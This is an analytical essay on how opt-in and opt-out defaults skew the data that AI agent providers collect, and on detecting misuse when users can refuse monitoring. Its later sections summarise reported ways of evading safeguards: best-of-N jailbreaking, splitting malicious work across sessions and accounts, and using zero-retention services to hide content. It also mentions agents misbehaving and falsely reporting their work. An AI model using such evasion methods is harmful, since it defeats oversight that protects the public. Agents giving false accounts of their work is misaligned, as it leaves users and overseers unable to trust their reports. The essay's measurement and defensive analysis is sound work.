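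The 12-point gap combines the effects of the default and the phone call, and a personal call is known to improve recruitment by itself. Junghans and colleagues reply that the call is part of the method, since an opt-in rule forbids it. That is reasonable for anyone choosing between the two procedures, but it means the trial cannot isolate the effect of the default. The trial also enrolled nobody merely for failing to respond, since every patient at the clinic had agreed to an appointment, travelled there and given written consent. In opt-out telemetry, a developer who never opens the settings menu can take part for years.

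Other evidence from medical recruitment is limited. The review *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials* found only one usable comparison of opt-out and opt-in consent, involving 152 people. Opt-out consent raised recruitment by 19 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from 3 to 35 points and the reviewers rated their certainty as low.

Some much larger figures measure how many people researchers can approach, not how many take part. *Enhancing study recruitment through implementation of an opt-out, cold contact process* reports that when MUSC, a health system in South Carolina, moved to opt-out contact for research, its pool of potential recruits grew by more than 3,000%. Many of those patients may still have said no.

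### The average effect, and the dispute over nudges

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

The variation in results matters at least as much as the average. Defaults significantly increased uptake in 46 of the 58 results, had no significant effect in ten, and significantly reduced uptake in two. Chance differences between samples accounted for only 2% of the variation. Defaults had more influence on consumer purchases and less on environmental choices, perhaps because people hold stronger views about the environment, though Jachimowicz and colleagues call this explanation speculative.

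In 2022 researchers disputed the average effect of nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. A review by Mertens and colleagues had put it at 0.43 standard deviations, based on 447 results. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues argued in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) that journals had published successes and left out failures. After correcting for this, they estimated an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations.

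Maier and colleagues were less negative about defaults than their title suggests. They grouped defaults with other nudges that change the structure of a decision. The corrected estimate for that group was 0.12, with the evidence evenly balanced between an effect and no effect. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also got averages near zero but named defaults as an exception. They cited Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked their own collection for publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, though they advised caution because the test works poorly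 when results vary so much.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reopened the argument in September. The correction methods assume that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the published estimates are positive, so a curve centred near zero requires many unpublished negative results. The same data would appear if most nudges had tiny positive effects and a few had large ones. Replication Index therefore averages only the positive half of each fitted curve and gets 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. This is a fair reply to the claim that all the successes were flukes. But the positive half of a bell curve has a positive average even when the whole curve is centred on zero, so a designer cannot use either figure to predict whether the next nudge will work.

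Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calls averages across such different interventions meaningless, corrected or not. Another reason to distrust these averages is that nudges have smaller effects in ordinary practice than in published studies. Regression to the Meat's *Scaled up, I expect defaults to reduce* cites DellaVigna and Linos's finding that nudges moved behaviour by about 8.7 percentage points in published studies and 1.4 in trials run by government nudge units.

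The study that most resembles a new default is the better guide to its effect. Automatic enrolment through payroll has produced differences of 48 percentage points in participation among thousands of employees, and publication bias could hardly explain differences that large. Studies of a single visible question, answered in a few seconds by people paid to complete surveys, have held up much less well.

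### Why people stay, and a setting in a configuration file

Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three causes of the default effect. Changing the default takes effort. People may read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. They may also treat it as something they already have, and so give more weight to what they would lose by changing it than to what they would gain.

To compare the causes, two trained raters scored how strongly each study involved each one. Defaults worked better where people were likely to see the default as a recommendation or feel that the option was already theirs. Effort made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. It can vary a lot outside the laboratory. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, then began requiring a notarised statement.

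Suppose that users of a coding agent can change its telemetry only by editing one line in a configuration file. Each cause predicts something different:

- *Effort* predicts that most people will stay with either default. Typing the line takes seconds, but a user first has to learn that it exists, find its name and work out which value means "off". A prompt with two buttons should remove most of the effect, and so should an administrator's script that sets the value on every machine.
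- *Implied recommendation* should have little influence on people who never see the setting, since they cannot read advice into it. It matters for those who come across it in the documentation, and what they infer depends on whether they trust the company. An "off" setting can likewise suggest that a system is unsafe, which was Valsorda's worry in the Go debate.
- *Treating the default as one's own* predicts little for a new user with no attachment to either value. It predicts much more resistance when a company turns on collection for existing users, who had privacy and now stand to lose it.

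For a buried setting, effort is probably the most important of the three, but the pooled studies tested it least. A field experiment in Afghanistan provides some evidence. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock and colleagues assigned employees to savings accounts with different defaults and found that automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50% matching contribution from the employer. They attributed this mainly to the mental effort of considering the options and the temptation to put it off, and less to physical inconvenience. This suggests that people can stay with a default even when changing it takes only one line.

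A developer who does not know that an agent sends usage data has made no choice about it, unlike one who keeps the default to avoid effort, follow advice or stay with a familiar arrangement. The German pension result, where the default had more influence on people who did not know their status, fits this. A participation rate of 95% under a hidden opt-out setting would therefore be very weak evidence of how many users agreed to take part.

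### When people refuse in large numbers

Defaults have less influence on people who already know what they want. White and colleagues (2021) also found in *The Limits of Defaults* that the default's advantage shrank or disappeared when people took longer to decide. A public controversy can create both conditions by giving people a strong opinion and a reason to stop and look for the setting.

In May 2021, NHS Digital, which then ran the national data systems of England's health service, announced that on 1 July it would start collecting family doctors' records for planning and research, including those of every patient who had not objected. Doctors' organisations and privacy campaigners complained that most patients had not heard of the plan and had only weeks to act. In June alone, more than a million people registered a national data opt-out, bringing the total to around one patient in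 twenty. The government first postponed the collection to September and then, in July, dropped the start date.

Roughly 95% of patients had still not opted out, so the default had worked by the usual measure. The programme stalled anyway because the people who objected were numerous, well informed and supported by many of the doctors who held the records. A national data opt-out also covers other uses of a patient's confidential data for research and planning, so the badly received launch reduced the data available to existing projects too.

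Many of those who opted out may also have misunderstood what they had refused. The national opt-out, which took a few minutes online, restricted how NHS Digital could share records after collecting them from surgeries, but it did not stop the collection. To keep their records at the surgery, patients had to give the practice a separate form.

People who distrust whoever set a default may take its implied recommendation as a warning. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less effect on such people, and other work suggesting that an opt-out default can even lower uptake. Several Go users told Cox that they would react this way, taking part under opt-in but not under opt-out. Such people are probably a small minority of users, but in a developer tool they may include those who write the most useful bug reports.

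### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple's tracking prompt is the largest public example of something close to an active choice. Since April 2021, an iPhone app that wants to track its user across other companies' apps and websites has had to show a prompt with two buttons, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". Before then, apps could use the phone's advertising identifier unless the owner had found and turned on a setting to limit it.

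Estimates of how many iPhone users allow tracking depend heavily on which users the analyst counts. In the first weeks of Apple's tracking prompt, Flurry, an analytics company, put the daily rate at about 4% of users in the United States and 12% worldwide. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising, later reported rates above 40% among people who had actually seen the prompt. Many users never see it, because one switch lets them refuse all tracking requests in advance, and some apps never ask. For people who have used that switch, tracking is off by default.

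Even the higher figure is far below the 88.5% who accepted survey invitations in 2002 when neither answer was preselected. Without a default, people respond to the request itself, so participation can be high or low. Willis observes in *Why Not Privacy by Default?* that most consumers oppose tracking but want many of the benefits it can bring. Because their feelings are mixed, the description on the screen matters a great deal. Apple's prompt refers to tracking "across other companies' apps and websites" and leaves the app's developer only a short space to explain why.

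### No published rates for AI agents

No major provider of AI agents appears to have published the share of its users who allow or refuse training, telemetry or transcript sharing. The companies must have these numbers, since Anthropic could have counted the answers to its 2025 question about training and GitHub can count the Copilot users who have opted out. The nearest public measurement in developer tools is Go's figure for systems reporting each week under opt-in telemetry.

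The studies above support only rough expectations. A usage-metrics setting that most developers never see will probably stay at the provider's default unless a dispute draws attention to it. A visible question about training on someone's code could plausibly get a response anywhere between the early results of Apple's prompt and those of the survey panel. The response would depend on the wording, trust in the company and what users thought they would get in return.

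If providers publish rates, the denominator will matter as much as it does for Apple. Dividing acceptances by all accounts, by people who saw the question, or by people who answered it could give three very different figures for the same product. Business accounts would need to be counted separately, since one administrator's decision may cover thousands of developers who never saw a question.

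## How opt-in data can misrepresent users

A participation rate measures how many people share their sessions, not whether those sessions resemble everyone else's. Consent bias is the error that arises when people who agree to share data differ from those who do not. Suppose that careful programmers are more willing to share and also better at preventing an agent from misbehaving. The shared sessions would then understate how often the agent misbehaves, and collecting more sessions from similar programmers would not correct the error.

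### Meng's formula

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for this error. For the rate of misbehaviour in agent sessions, it is

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

The error is the rate among recorded sessions minus the rate among all sessions, and f is the share of sessions that the provider records. σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across all sessions, which equals √(p(1 − p)) for a yes-or-no outcome with a true rate of p. ρ is the correlation across all sessions between being recorded and containing misbehaviour. It is negative if sessions with misbehaviour are less likely to be recorded.

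To derive the formula, let R be 1 for a recorded session and 0 for any other, and let G be 1 for a session with misbehaviour and 0 for one without. The average of R is f, so the misbehaviour rate among recorded sessions is the average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. The covariance is the correlation of R and G multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing the covariance by f gives the formula. The formula holds however people came to take part, provided someone has labelled the recorded sessions correctly.

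If a provider picks sessions at random, ρ will be close to zero and will get closer as the population grows. With ten million sessions, it would typically be about 0.0003. If users decide whether to opt in, ρ depends on their reasons and need not shrink in larger populations.

No provider appears to have published these quantities for a coding agent, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an agent misbehaves in 2% of all sessions, that users share 10% of sessions, and that ρ is −0.01. Then σ is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14, the square-root term is 3, and

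error = −0.01 × 3 × 0.14 = −0.0042.

The shared sessions would show a rate of about 1.6%.

An appendix to *Addressing selection bias and measurement error in COVID-19 case count data* (2020) shows how to convert a correlation into a difference between two participation rates. In the example, a correlation of −0.01 between misbehaviour and sharing means that the provider receives 7.9% of the sessions with misbehaviour and 10.0% of the others. To produce that correlation, users would only have to be about a fifth less likely to share a session in which the agent misbehaved.

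Meng also works out how large a random sample would have to be to give an equally accurate average. This effective sample size is approximately

f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) = 0.111 / 0.0001 ≈ 1,100.

The formula does not include the number of sessions collected. As long as users share a tenth of all sessions and ρ stays the same, ten million shared sessions give an estimate of the rate no more accurate than 1,100 random ones would.

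The usual margin of error does not reveal this bias, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With 1,000 shared sessions, a standard 95% interval around the observed rate would run from about 0.8% to 2.4%, which includes the true figure. With 10,000 it would run from 1.3% to 1.8%, and with a million from 1.56% to 1.60%.

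The next table repeats the calculation for a system in which 90% of sessions reach the provider.

| | 10% recorded | 90% recorded | 90% recorded, stronger selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (ρ) | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Sessions with misbehaviour that reach the provider | 7.9% | 87.9% | 71.1% |
| Other sessions that reach the provider | 10.0% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| Observed rate (true rate 2%) | 1.58% | 1.95% | 1.58% |
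| Equivalent random sample | 1,100 | 90,000 | 1,100 |

If the correlation stays the same, 90% participation makes the data worth about eighty times as much. But the correlation might change, because most people outside an opt-in system have done nothing, whereas people outside an opt-out system have made an effort to leave and may be more unusual. For the larger dataset to mislead as badly as the smaller one, users would have to withhold 29% of the sessions with misbehaviour and only about 10% of the rest.

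Meng gives an example from the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between responding and intending to vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would give an estimate of Trump's vote share no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400.

He could calculate the correlation only because the election revealed the true result. A provider cannot estimate it from shared sessions alone, since they all have R = 1. Without assumptions about the missing sessions, a provider that sees a tenth of its sessions and finds misbehaviour in 1.58% of them can conclude only that the overall rate lies between 0.16% and 90%. If it sees nine-tenths and finds misbehaviour in 1.95% of them, the range is 1.8% to 11.8%, which is still wide but might be usable.

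The effective sample size describes how accurate an average is. A million shared sessions in the first example would still contain nearly 16,000 real cases of misbehaviour for engineers to study.

### Who agrees to share medical records

Medical researchers can often measure consent bias directly, because hospitals hold basic information about patients who refuse. *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 17 studies that needed patients' permission to use their records. Of the 161,604 eligible patients, 66.9% agreed, with rates in individual studies ranging from 36.6% to 92.9%. Some of the patients who did not agree were never asked, because researchers in five of the studies could not approach everyone who was eligible.

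Participants differed from non-participants on every characteristic that Kho and colleagues examined, but in no consistent direction. All six studies that reported on health found a difference. In two, participants had more illness or disability than non-participants, and in three they had less or reported better health. In the sixth, a study of children in intensive care, participation varied with the risk of death.

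How researchers recruit can also change the bias. In the first phase of a Canadian stroke registry, participants were younger than non-participants. After the investigators changed how they recruited, the age difference disappeared, but women became less likely than men to take part. The investigators eventually judged the bias serious enough to stop the registry's follow-up surveys and record linkage.

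de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, compared the two defaults for the reuse of health records. Across 13 opt-in studies, 84% of people consented, against 96.8% in the one study that used only opt-out. The gap looks small because of how the opt-in studies asked. The three largest supplied more than four-fifths of the people approached, and all three asked during a phone interview or a hospital visit. When researchers asked by post, the average was 56.5%.

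Only one study in the review tested both defaults. In a 2012 trial in South Australia, Berry and colleagues wrote to 1,129 mothers about linking their babies' vaccination and hospital records, and randomly assigned them to opt-in or opt-out. Consent was 21% under opt-in and 95.6% under opt-out. In the opt-in group, mothers with a university education were 3.4 times as likely to consent as those who had left school by about 16, and those in the highest income band were twice as likely as those in the lowest. Neither difference was significant in the opt-out group. Only 25 mothers in that group refused, so a difference would have been hard to detect. Their absence could not have distorted the results much, because removing 4.4% of a group can shift the share with any characteristic by at most 4.4 percentage points.

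De Man and colleagues conclude that people who opt in are more often male, better educated, richer and healthier. The evidence for some of this is thin. Only one of the four opt-in studies that compared the sexes found a difference. The evidence on education is more consistent, since both studies that examined it found that people who consented were better educated. De Man and colleagues caution that only two studies in the review used an opt-out procedure.

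Even when most people participate, a sample can be unrepresentative for some questions. About 90% of patients with invasive breast cancer consented to join a New Zealand registry that the review includes. Among those who consented, 3% had metastatic disease (cancer that had spread), compared with 13% of the rest. Records from consenters alone would have understated the share with metastatic disease by about a quarter. By Meng's formula, data from the 8,282 women who consented would estimate that share only about as accurately as a random sample of a few hundred patients. The registry did not distinguish patients who declined from those whom nobody had asked, so some of those who did not consent may never have refused.

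An opt-in dataset can also lose a group completely, as *The impact of consent on observational research* (Macleod and Watt, 2008) shows. In the late 1990s, Macleod and Watt compared the care of affluent and deprived women with breast cancer, using records for which they did not then need consent. They later asked the women's permission for a questionnaire. When they repeated the analysis with only those who agreed, the dataset contained no women whose cancer was locally advanced or metastatic at diagnosis, so it could not have been used to study their care.

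A software company cannot use either review to predict which way its own opt-in data will be skewed. Sicker patients were missing from some studies and overrepresented in others, and there is even less reason to expect a pattern from one group of patients to hold for programmers.

### How losing some users changed the picture of the rest

Consent rules can also change what a company sees of the people who remain in its data. *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) studied the effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and required websites to obtain clear consent for tracking visitors with cookies, small files that identify a browser. The data came from a company that placed advertisements on travel websites and used cookies to follow visitors. The study compared sites in five European countries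 with sites in the United States, Canada and Russia over the same weeks.

The company saw about 12.5% fewer cookies on the European sites. Some sites had not yet complied, so this figure is not the refusal rate. The remaining visitors were easier to follow. Before the change, about 6% of the cookies seen in a given week appeared again four weeks later. That share then rose by about half a percentage point, a relative increase of roughly 8%.

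Aridor and colleagues tested two explanations for why the average visitor history became longer. People may consent mainly on sites they use often, so the visitors left in a company's data would be those who visit more frequently. Alternatively, people who had protected themselves by deleting or blocking cookies may have switched to refusing consent. Someone who deletes cookies looks like a new visitor each time, so one person can fill a dataset with many short, false histories. Once that person refuses consent, those histories disappear. They found evidence for both explanations, but stronger evidence for the second. Part of the increase therefore came from losing these short histories, without anyone visiting more often.

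Changing the default could cause similar problems for a provider. In the invented example, moving from 10% to 90% participation with the same correlation would raise the measured rate of misbehaviour by almost a quarter, from 1.58% to 1.95%, even though the agent had not changed. A biased sample can still show a trend fairly well if the same kinds of people keep sharing the same kinds of session. A provider loses that advantage if it releases a new model and changes its privacy settings in the same month.

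### Which agent users are likely to be missing

Public collections of shared sessions give some idea of who volunteers. *SWE-chat* (2026) gathers opted-in developers' coding-agent sessions from public GitHub repositories, so it contains little of companies' private code. The most common type of user in it is the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and meticulously corrects the agent's work. Perhaps most users of coding agents are like this, or perhaps such people are especially willing to contribute to a research dataset, but we can't tell which from the dataset.

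A few enthusiasts can also dominate a voluntary pool. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) selected 100 of 716 SWE-chat sessions and balanced them across repositories, because a random draw would have taken about 30 from a single codebase. The mix of tools can be uneven too. Of the 20,574 sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), 6,648 came from Claude Code and only 366 from GitHub Copilot, while 8,631 came from early exports that did not record which agent the developer had used.

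When users decide also matters. Someone who chooses individual sessions to share afterwards already knows what the agent did, unlike someone who turned on sharing in advance. *ShareChat* (2025), which collects chatbot conversations that users had published through links, acknowledges that people probably share the ones they consider appropriate or valuable. Claude Code's transcript request also comes after the work has begun, when a frustrated user might be keen to send evidence or too annoyed to answer. When users decide this late, the outcome directly influences whether they share, which could make ρ much larger than if they decided once, in advance.

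Leaving out a group changes the estimate by

(share of sessions missing) × (rate among the rest − rate in the missing group).

An estimate of misbehaviour from opt-in data is too low if the missing group has more misbehaviour than everyone else, and too high if it has less. For the groups most likely to be missing, the direction of the error is partly guesswork.

Regulated firms such as banks and hospitals often cannot share transcripts, and many providers exclude business customers from collection by default. If these firms limit what an agent may access and have staff review its changes, their sessions probably contain fewer unauthorised actions, so leaving them out would make the measured rate too high. Their old and complicated software could have the opposite effect by giving an agent more opportunities to fail and cover up the failure.

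Security-conscious developers who refuse telemetry on principle may also run agents in isolated environments and read each command before approving it. Their absence from the data would tend to raise a misbehaviour rate based on what agents actually did. It would lower a rate based on users' complaints, because these developers are more likely to notice when something is wrong.

Opt-in data will usually omit automated pipelines, because an agent that runs overnight on a build server has no one to answer a prompt to opt in. The agent also has no one to correct it or clarify its instructions. If that leads to more misbehaviour, opt-in data will understate the rate, although many pipelines repeat narrow tasks that an agent may handle reliably. Under opt-out, these pipelines stay in the data unless an administrator turns collection off, so changing the default could take them from almost absent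 to a large part of the sample. An administrator could also remove thousands of sessions at once by changing one line in a shared configuration file.

People who misuse agents deliberately have the clearest reason to refuse, and their absence lowers any estimate of misuse.

### Reweighting to known totals

A provider usually knows some facts about all its sessions, such as the type of account, the operating system and whether a person was present. It can use these to give more weight to sessions from groups that are underrepresented in the shared data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pipelines account for 40% of all sessions and interactive use for 60%, and that agents misbehave in 3.5% of pipeline sessions and 1% of interactive ones. The overall rate is 2%. If pipelines supply only a tenth of the shared sessions, the unweighted rate among shared sessions is 1.25%. Giving each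 shared pipeline session a weight of 4 and each interactive one a weight of 2/3 brings the estimate back to 2%.

The correction works because the pipelines that share data are typical of pipelines in general. If only well-run pipelines shared, and their rate were 2% instead of 3.5%, the weighted estimate would be 1.4%, and nothing in the shared data would reveal the mistake. Reweighting cannot correct for differences that nobody has measured. It also cannot correct for a group that shares no data, which almost happened with Windows users in Go's early reports.

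Uneven weights also make an estimate less precise. In this example, they reduce the usual measure of effective sample size from 10,000 sessions to 5,000. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that this measure accounts for uneven weights but does not account for any remaining selection bias. A provider could therefore report an effective sample size of 5,000 even when the estimate is wrong by a third.

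Election polls show how large the remaining error can be. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined a survey of 60,000 Americans before and after the 2024 presidential election. The survey's organisers had matched respondents to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race, but the sample still underestimated Trump's share of the vote in every state. In Texas, the estimate from 4,222 responses was about as accurate as one from 19 randomly sampled responses. Restricting the sample to confirmed voters reduced the typical error across states by just one percentage point, from 13 to 12.

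Adding the actual election result to the weights removed the bias, but that result is only known after the election. Chooi also tried a correction that could have been made beforehand, using the correlations from 2016. This reduced the typical error to 5 points, largely because the bias had been similar in the two elections. A provider could use this method if it had once measured the bias in its shared sessions, but it would have to keep checking that measurement, because new models and new kinds of customer can change the relationship between sharing and misbehaviour in much less time than passes between elections.

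Kho and colleagues suggest that researchers who need consent record a few important facts about everyone eligible, compare participants with non-participants during recruitment, and then try harder to reach the missing groups. For an agent, this might mean collecting basic counts from all sessions, such as the number of commands and failed tests, while keeping transcripts opt-in. The comparison is useful only if the facts are well chosen, and it requires collecting some data from people who have refused to share transcripts.

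### Prompting users at random

A provider can avoid the bias of recruiting through a blog or a conference by asking a random subset of users, as the Go team partly did when it showed its prompt to random VS Code users. The provider then also knows how many people saw the question. But the people who accept are still volunteers, so they are not a random sample of users.

A provider can learn more about this bias by randomly varying how strongly it asks users to opt in. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues used random differences in the incentive to answer a survey about work. They linked the survey to records covering the whole population and found large differences in employment outcomes between participants and non-participants, which an analyst with only the survey data could not have seen. They also show how to use the random incentives to detect and adjust for such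 bias.

In an invented example, one random group of users sees a single request to share their sessions, and 10% accept. A second random group also gets a reminder, and 20% accept. The rate of misbehaviour is 1.6% in the first group's shared sessions and 1.8% in the second's. If the reminder only adds people, those it added must have a rate of 2.0%, because (0.2 × 1.8 − 0.1 × 1.6) / 0.1 = 2.0. More reluctant users apparently have more misbehaviour in their sessions, so the 1.6% estimate was too low. If everyone who still declined resembles the people who needed a reminder, the overall rate is about 1.96%.

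That last assumption matters most, because 80% of users refused even after the reminder, and they may differ from people who only needed a second request. Finding the same rate in the two groups would have been mildly reassuring, but it would not have ruled out bias among those who never accept.

### Comparing the data with a survey

A separate survey can ask people who refuse telemetry about their work, their employer and how they use agents. The Go team's developer survey, for example, showed that the telemetry contained too many VS Code users. But surveys miss people too, and someone who dislikes telemetry may also dislike questionnaires. Even very large surveys can mislead, as *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) showed by comparing survey estimates with official vaccination counts.

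Surveys also miss some misbehaviour, because developers cannot report an agent's false claim if they believed it. A survey can help show which users are missing from the transcripts, but it is a poor substitute for the transcripts themselves.

### Requiring a small random sample

The most direct remedy is to examine a small share of sessions chosen at random, without letting users refuse. If the true rate of misbehaviour is 2%, a random sample of 5,000 sessions gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. That would be precise enough to suggest that a rate of 1.58% from a million volunteered sessions was too low. The provider could then use the random sample to estimate the rate and the volunteered sessions to study how the misbehaviour happens.

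The intrusion would be small on average but not negligible for heavy users. If the provider sampled 5,000 of ten million sessions, or one in 2,000, a developer who ran 500 of the ten million would have about a 22% chance of having at least one examined. A sample of this size also gives poor estimates for small groups. If one kind of customer accounted for 1% of sessions, the sample would include about 50 of theirs, and the provider would expect to find one case of misbehaviour among them.

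Random selection does not correct labelling errors. *Addressing selection bias and measurement error in COVID-19 case count data* includes calculations for a test that wrongly flags 2.4% of negative cases and misses 13% of positive ones. If the true rate of misbehaviour was 2%, a safety classifier with those error rates would flag about 4.1% of sessions, because false alarms among the many sessions without misbehaviour would outnumber the missed cases. That error is five times as large as the consent bias in the first example. The provider would need people to check a sample of the classifier's decisions, including sessions it had passed as safe.

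A random sample also represents only the population the provider draws it from. If customers with zero data retention (ZDR) are exempt, the results don't cover their sessions. Firms that cannot accept any required review may move to another provider or run a model on their own machines. The provider could then measure its remaining sessions accurately while knowing less about how agents behave at the firms that left.

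## Detecting deliberate misuse when users can refuse monitoring

Someone using an agent to commit fraud may refuse monitoring to avoid being caught, whereas patients who withhold medical records are rarely trying to hide the illness that researchers are studying. Even an accurate estimate of how common misuse is would not be enough for the provider, which has to find the account responsible to stop the fraud.

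### One service under three rules

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has a million accounts and 500 belong to people who misuse it. A safety classifier examines the sessions of every monitored account. It catches 80% of the misusers it examines and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Assume for now that the provider sees nothing from accounts that refuse monitoring.

Opt-in monitoring covers 10% of ordinary users and 1% of misusers. Opt-out monitoring covers 95% of ordinary users and 40% of misusers. Required monitoring covers everyone.

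| | Opt-in | Opt-out | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users monitored | 99,950 | 949,525 | 999,500 |
| Misusers monitored | 5 | 200 | 500 |
| Misusers caught | 4 | 160 | 400 |
| False flags | about 100 | about 950 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 4% | 14% | 29% |

Required monitoring produces the most false flags, but each flag is also more likely to be right. The ratio of correct flags to false ones is

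(0.8 / 0.001) × (misusers monitored / ordinary users monitored).

The classifier fixes the first term at 800. The second term depends on who takes part. It falls from about 1 in 2,000 under required monitoring to 1 in 4,750 under opt-out and 1 in 20,000 under opt-in. For every misuser they caught, investigators would have to check 3.5 flags under required monitoring, 7 under opt-out and 26 under opt-in.

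Low participation explains most of the shortfall under opt-in. If misusers had joined at the same 10% rate as everyone else, the classifier would have caught 40 of them, and self-selection cuts that to 4. Under opt-out, self-selection causes nearly all of the shortfall. If only 5% of misusers had opted out, the classifier would still have caught 380.

Of the 50,275 accounts that opt out of monitoring, 300 (0.6%) belong to misusers, about 12 times the average rate for the whole service. Opting out is still very weak evidence against any individual, because 167 ordinary users opt out for every misuser. If the provider ran its classifier on these accounts anyway, it would catch 240 misusers with only about 50 false flags. These would therefore be the accounts most worth monitoring, but the provider would have to break its promise not to monitor them, and misusers would have no reason to opt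 out once they learned of this.

### Careless and careful misusers

Nobody has published real participation rates for misusers, so the 1% and the 60% are guesses. Defaults probably influence criminals too, since some are careless and may never look for a privacy setting. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes workers at a Cambodian scam operation who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes Iranian propagandists who hid their location with foreign phone numbers but then repeatedly named their employers in conversation.

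Careful misusers are more likely to look for a way to refuse monitoring, so a voluntary system would tend to catch the less capable ones. A provider that judged the problem by the number of people caught would then underestimate what it had missed. Similarly, in biology, Anthropic treats openly stated malice as a sign that someone is unsophisticated.

The same report describes a platform whose operators used a privacy arrangement to avoid scrutiny. The platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. It disguised where its traffic came from and used a zero data retention (ZDR) service to hide the content. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request from the platform for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended any harm, and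 such research can also help in developing vaccines.

### Misuse spread over requests, sessions and accounts

A single request often provides too little evidence to justify doing anything. In the invented service, the odds that a given account belongs to a misuser start at about 1 to 2,000. Suppose a certain request is twice as common among misusers as among other users. One such request doubles the odds to 1 to 1,000. If each were independent evidence, ten such requests would multiply the original odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to about 1 to 2. Real requests are not independent, since a legitimate security tester may make dozens of similar ones in an afternoon, so the evidence would build up more slowly.

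Some attacks also depend on repetition. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that the model will answer one. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. A reviewer who saw only one failed attempt would see an ordinary refusal.

Several groups in the Anthropic report deliberately split up their work. A weapons-engineering cell in Yemen spread its work over many sessions so that none revealed the full purpose, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. An Iranian malware developer had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, then had more success in later sessions by breaking the work into smaller tasks. Other users, such as a Russian procurement manager who asked for price quotations, tender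 documents and lists of suppliers, didn't need to disguise anything because each request looked mundane on its own.

Even a complete conversation may not show what it is being used for. A China-based app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles on apps that claimed to be fully human. The profiles talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model read like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation showed the deception or the payments. To detect the misuse, a reviewer would have had to compare many conversations or look at the apps.

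Other operations used several accounts. Anthropic reported that one man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. OpenAI (2025) linked a group of accounts developing malware to a single Russian-speaking operator. In a Russian drone project, eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic found had done only ordinary freelance work, so reviewing those eight alone would not have revealed the misuse.

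Refusals hinder detection more when the evidence is split between accounts. If each of two accounts has a 10% chance of being monitored, the provider will see both only 1% of the time. At 95% participation, it will see both about 90% of the time. These figures assume the two settings are independent, but a person with 29 accounts would probably choose the same setting on all of them.

Even when an agent resends a session's history, comparing separate sessions or accounts requires some record. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* therefore argues that analysing each interaction separately and discarding it immediately is not enough. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) agrees, noting that a single interaction may not reveal risks such as repeated probing of safeguards, coordination between accounts and threats disguised as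 routine research.

Both companies were announcing products designed to solve this problem, so they had a commercial reason to stress it. But they are competitors, and they had taken different positions that summer on whether providers should hold customers' data. Their agreement about what single-request screening misses is therefore more persuasive than either company's claim alone.

### How much live screening already catches

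The worked example assumed that refusing monitoring hides everything, but live screening continues under ZDR. Let L be the share of misusers that live screening would catch by itself, and q the share of misusers who accept full monitoring. Then

misusers caught = 500 × [0.8q + L(1 − q)].

| Caught by live screening alone (L) | Opt-in | Opt-out | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 160 | 400 |
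| 30% | about 150 | 250 | 400 |
| 70% | about 350 | 370 | 400 |

If live screening catches 70% of misusers, letting people refuse the rest of the monitoring reduces detection only a little, even under opt-in, but refusal reduces it greatly if live screening catches almost none. The case for keeping data therefore depends heavily on L, the share of misusers that live screening catches. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an estimate of it.

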